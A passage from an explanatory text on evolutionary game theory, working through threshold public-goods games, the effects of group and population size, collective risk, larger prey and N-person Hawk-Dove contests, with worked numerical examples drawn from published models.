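| 2 | 1.50 | 1.67 | −0.17 |

A player whose partners both sit idle should sit idle too, as in the Stag Hunt. A player whose partners both row should also sit idle, as in the snowdrift game. If a share *x* of the population rows, both partners row with probability x² and exactly one does with probability 2x(1 − x), so the advantage of rowing is

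(F/3)(4x − 3x²) − 1,

which is zero at

x = [2 ± √(4 − 9/F)]/3.

For F = 2.5 the two solutions are 0.46 and 0.88. If the share of rowers starts below 0.46, rowing dies out because a rower too seldom finds another. From any mixed start above 0.46, the population settles at 88% rowers. The game therefore combines the bottleneck of a Stag Hunt with a stable mixture like that of the Hawk-Dove game. As in the Hawk-Dove game, the average payoff in the mixture (1.28) is lower than under full cooperation (1.50).

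Below F = 2.25 the square root has no real value and idlers always do better than rowers. At F = 2.25 the two points appear together at x = 2/3. As F rises they move apart, and at F = 3 the upper one, the mixture, reaches x = 1. Above F = 3 a rower gets back more from its own effort than it puts in, even when both partners row, so only the threshold remains. Pacheco and colleagues proved that the same sequence occurs for any group size N and any M between 1 and N. The two points always appear at x = M/N, and full cooperation replaces the mixture when F reaches N.

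The mixture can therefore collapse without much warning. If F falls slowly from 2.5, the share of rowers declines from 88% to 67% and then drops to zero once F falls below 2.25. Restoring F to 2.5 doesn't bring the rowers back, because their share is now below the threshold.

### When the group is most of the population

Selection can reverse direction if the population is not much larger than the group. Suppose there is no cutoff, and contributions in a group of ten are multiplied by 12 and shared equally. Each contribution of 1 then returns 1.2 to every member, including the contributor. In a very large population, selection always favors cooperators because each gains 0.2 by contributing.

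But the same contribution also gives 1.2 to each of the nine partners, who are the contributor's competitors. In a population of Z, any other individual is one of those partners with probability 9/(Z − 1), so it gains 10.8/(Z − 1) on average. That equals the contributor's 0.2 when Z = 55. In a smaller population, contributing helps the average competitor more than it helps the contributor, so defectors have the advantage. If the whole population is one group, everyone receives the same benefit but only cooperators contribute, so cooperators do worse than defectors however large F is. Pacheco and colleagues connect this with spite, which also appeared in very small populations playing two-player games.

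They then required five cooperators out of ten, with F still at 12. In a very large population, there is only a threshold above which cooperators do better. In a population of 20, cooperators do better only when they make up about half of it. Near full cooperation, groups almost always have five cooperators, so the comparison is the same as without a cutoff. Defectors therefore keep their advantage near full cooperation until the population exceeds 55.

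In the boat with F = 2.5, counting partners in the same way shows that rowers never earn more than idlers in a population of 16 or fewer. In a population of 20, rowers earn more when 12 to 14 people row. In a population of 100, they earn more when 48 to 85 people row, which is close to the range of 46% to 88% in a very large population.

### Larger groups

*Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) studies a game in which every member of a group receives a fixed benefit in full if at least M members cooperate, regardless of group size. A player's cooperation matters only if exactly M − 1 others cooperate, in which case the player is *pivotal*. Cooperators have the advantage when the probability of being pivotal, multiplied by the benefit, exceeds the cost of cooperating.

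Suppose a group succeeds if at least two members cooperate. Success adds 5 to every member's payoff, and cooperating subtracts 1 from the cooperator's payoff. A player then does better by cooperating if the probability that exactly one other member cooperates is above one fifth.

| Group size | Threshold | Stable mixture | Success at the mixture | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 89% | 96% | 3.9 |
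| 5 | 6% | 55% | 87% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 3% | 27% | 79% | 3.7 |

Both points fall as the group grows, because a smaller share of cooperators supplies the same number per group. Cooperation is therefore easier to start but settles at a lower level. Nöldeke and Peña note that they had proved in 2018 that cooperation falls in this way at every interior point in a large class of games.

Nöldeke and Peña proved that, at the stable mixture, both the chance of success and the average payoff fall as the group grows, even though a larger group has more potential contributors. This supports the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that larger groups are worse at serving their common interests. In the example, the chance of success never falls below about 72%, however large the group. But if the cost of cooperating exceeded about 37% of the benefit, cooperation could not survive in a large enough group.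 When six cooperators are needed and the cost is a fifth of the benefit, the largest group that can sustain cooperation has 22 members.

These results assume that the required number of cooperators stays the same as the group grows. Suppose instead that all members but one must cooperate. A player is then pivotal when exactly one partner defects, so the figures in the table apply to defectors. Larger groups sustain more cooperation but need a much larger share of cooperators to start it. The threshold rises from 11% cooperators in a group of three to 45% in a group of five and 73% in a group of ten, while the stable mixture rises from 89% to 94% and 97%.

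### When a harder task helps

De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, shows that cooperation can benefit when a task requires more cooperators. In a group of three hunters with the running payoffs, success brings each hunter 5 and a cooperator gives up a hare worth 3. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being pivotal exceeds 3/5.

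If one hunter is enough, the population settles at 23% cooperators. If two are needed, a player is pivotal when exactly one of its two partners cooperates. The probability of this never exceeds one half, which is below the 0.6 needed to favor cooperation, so defection always wins. If all three are needed, a player is pivotal when both partners cooperate, and the probability of this approaches one as cooperators become more common. The game is then a Stag Hunt, in which cooperation spreads if the share of cooperators starts above √0.6, or about 77%.

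The same pattern appears in a group of seven if cooperating costs 35% of the benefit:

| Cooperators needed | Threshold | Stable cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 16% |
| 2 | 10% | 26% |
| 3, 4 or 5 | – | none |
| 6 | 74% | 90% |
| 7 | 84% | 100% |

When about half of the population cooperates, the number of cooperators varies a lot from group to group, so any particular number is unlikely. When nearly everyone or almost nobody cooperates, the number varies less and a player is more likely to be pivotal. Very easy and very demanding tasks can therefore reward cooperation where moderately difficult tasks do not. De Jaegher relates this to the "common-enemy" hypothesis that adversity encourages cooperation.

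The argument is better at explaining how cooperation survives than how it begins. De Jaegher treats the size of the cooperative basin as the probability that cooperation evolves. But a population that starts with no cooperators has to reach a much higher threshold when a task needs six cooperators than when it needs two.

### The risk of losing everything

Cooperation may also benefit players by preventing a loss. *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) models a game in which each player begins with an endowment and cooperators contribute a fixed fraction of it. If fewer than M members of a group contribute, there is a certain probability, called the risk, that everyone in the group loses what they have left.

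A contribution again matters only when it is pivotal, and then it removes the risk. The two strategies do equally well when the chance of being pivotal equals the cost divided by the risk. Without risk, contributing brings no benefit and defectors always do better. In the paper's example, three members of a group of six must contribute, and contributing costs a tenth of the endowment. The chance of being pivotal peaks at 35%, when 40% of the population contributes, so cooperation needs a risk of at least 29%.

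| Risk | Threshold | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | – | no cooperation |
| 0.3 | 34% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 63% |
| 1 | 12% | 74% |

A higher risk lowers the threshold and raises the share of cooperators in the mixture, and both changes help cooperation. When the cost is low enough for cooperation to survive, requiring more contributors raises both the threshold and that share.

Santos and Pacheco also simulated a population of 50 in which players imitated one another and sometimes changed strategy at random. When the risk was high, cooperators were in the majority most of the time, whatever the starting point, because the population crossed the low threshold by chance. Cooperation was most common in small groups, both when two contributors were enough at any group size and when half the group had to contribute. The largest groups had 48 members, and they probably failed partly because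 each contained almost the whole population.

In further simulations, some players belonged to many more groups than others, and the groups differed in size. This variation raised the stable share of cooperators, especially when the risk was high. Most groups were small, and once they had enough contributors, most of their members cooperated.

The researchers suggest that regional climate agreements may work better than world summits. The result for small groups only partly supports this, because each group in the model avoids its loss through its own contributions, while a region that cuts its emissions is still exposed to other regions' emissions. The model also keeps the risk fixed, whereas *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* argues that countries' perception of risk changes along with their policies.

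### Larger prey

A group often has more than one possible project. *Dying to cooperate* (Ibbotson, Jimenez-Romero and Page, 2021) gives the example of Lamalera, an Indonesian village where people can fish alone or join others to hunt sperm whales. It also describes an earlier model, *The Size of the Stag Determines the Level of Cooperation*, in which larger prey requires more hunters. In the model, when a new kind of prey comes within a population's reach, cooperation rises to the level needed to catch it. While the next kind remains out of reach, cooperation falls, because people hold back from an effort that cannot succeed.

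The fixed-benefit game gives a similar pattern. Suppose that two cooperators can catch a stag and four can also catch a whale, that each catch is worth 5 to every member, and that cooperating reduces a player's payoff by 1. A group of three can catch only the stag, and the stable share of cooperators is 89%. A group of four can also catch the whale, and full cooperation becomes stable. If larger groups have nothing bigger to hunt, the stable share falls to 94% in a group of five and 49% in a group of ten.

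The smaller prey also makes it easier for hunting the larger one to evolve. In a group of five with only whales to hunt, the threshold is 45%. If there are stags as well, it is 6%, because the first few cooperators can live off stags until there are enough cooperators to hunt whales. The simulated robots that learned to hunt boar before stag followed a similar path, although they also had to evolve coordination.

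Ibbotson and colleagues connect the model with economic history because landing a whale, mining coal or refining oil often required more people than catching a stag or burning wood. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the availability of larger projects caused the rise in cooperation.

### Several hawks at one prize

Hawk-Dove and the snowdrift game are the same for two players, but they have different extensions to larger groups. A cleared road helps everyone stuck in the snow, while a prize taken by hawks is lost to the doves. Chen, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games*, therefore model the contest separately. Doves share the prize V only if there are no hawks in the group. Otherwise the doves leave with nothing and the hawks fight over it, bearing a total injury cost of C for every hawk beyond the first. With *n*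 hawks, each expects

[V − (n − 1)C]/n,

which for two hawks is the familiar (V − C)/2.

Doves survive if C is greater than V/(N − 1), because a hawk in a group of hawks then expects to lose more than it wins. With a prize of 4, the injury cost must exceed 4 in pairs but only 1 in groups of five. With V = 4 and C = 10, the stable mixture changes as follows:

| Group size | Hawks | Groups with no hawk | Average payoff to the whole group |
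|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 2.40 |
| 3 | 25% | 41% | 2.22 |
| 5 | 15% | 45% | 2.11 |
| 10 | 7% | 47% | 2.03 |

As groups grow, the share of hawks falls steeply, but a larger group has more chances to include one, so peaceful groups become only slightly more common. Injuries use up 40% of the prize in pairs and almost half of it in groups of ten. Chen and colleagues found that doves always gain from larger groups in this model. Cooperators lose from them in the snowdrift-like case where one volunteer is enough, because each can leave the work to more people. The effect of larger groups on cooperators thus depends on whether the extra members are likely to help or to fight.

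In a second version, doves can drive hawks away if there are enough doves in the group. The doves lose some payoff for each hawk they expel, then share the prize. Suppose two doves in a group of three are enough, with a loss of 2 for expelling the single hawk. With V = 4 and C = 10, hawks now disappear from any population that starts with both types, because they get nothing against two doves and injure each other when there are fewer than two.

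If C is only 1, hawks would take over without this collective defence. With it, the population becomes all dove if it starts with more than 54% doves and all hawk if it starts with fewer, so the contest becomes a Stag Hunt. In groups of five, Chen and colleagues also found cases with both a threshold and a stable mixture, as in the boat example.

### How sharp must the cutoff be?

Few real tasks go from complete failure to complete success when one more helper joins. A rule from Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, helps to show which results still hold when success is gradual. The rule counts how often the advantage of cooperating changes sign as the number of cooperating partners rises from zero. The number of interior rest points equals the number of sign changes or is smaller by an even number.

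In the boat with F = 2.5, the signs are −, +, −, so there are either two interior points or none. The same pattern arises without a sharp cutoff if the benefit of an extra cooperator is less than its cost at first, then greater, then less again, as when the total benefit follows an S-shaped curve. If the cost is constant and each extra cooperator always adds more than the last, or always adds less, there is at most one interior point, so a threshold and a stable mixture cannot occur together.

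The boat example still has both a threshold and a mixture if a lone rower makes a little progress. If that progress is worth 0.2 to each person on board and the other benefits stay the same, the threshold rises from 46% to 51% and the mixture falls from 88% to 82%. The two points meet at 67% when the lone rower's progress is worth 1/3, and if it is worth slightly more, idlers always win. Partial success can therefore destroy cooperation, because the second rower then adds less.

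Neither the advantage of defectors in small populations nor the mixture of hawks and doves in larger groups depends on a cutoff, but the doves' collective defence in Chen and colleagues' model does. Cooperation falls as groups grow in many games without a cutoff, but Nöldeke and Peña's proof that the chance of success also falls is for a sharp cutoff. De Jaegher reports that harder tasks also help in Archetti and Scheuring's numerical examples with S-shaped benefits. The exact figures for collective risk depend on the cutoff because they are derived by assuming that only a pivotal contribution has any effect.

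When players can choose how much to contribute, a sharp cutoff can make cooperation less secure. In *Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games*, Deng and Chu (2011) found that contributing exactly the required amount is a fragile equilibrium, which players who contribute nothing can invade. With an S-shaped benefit, contributing more than half of the maximum can resist invasion.
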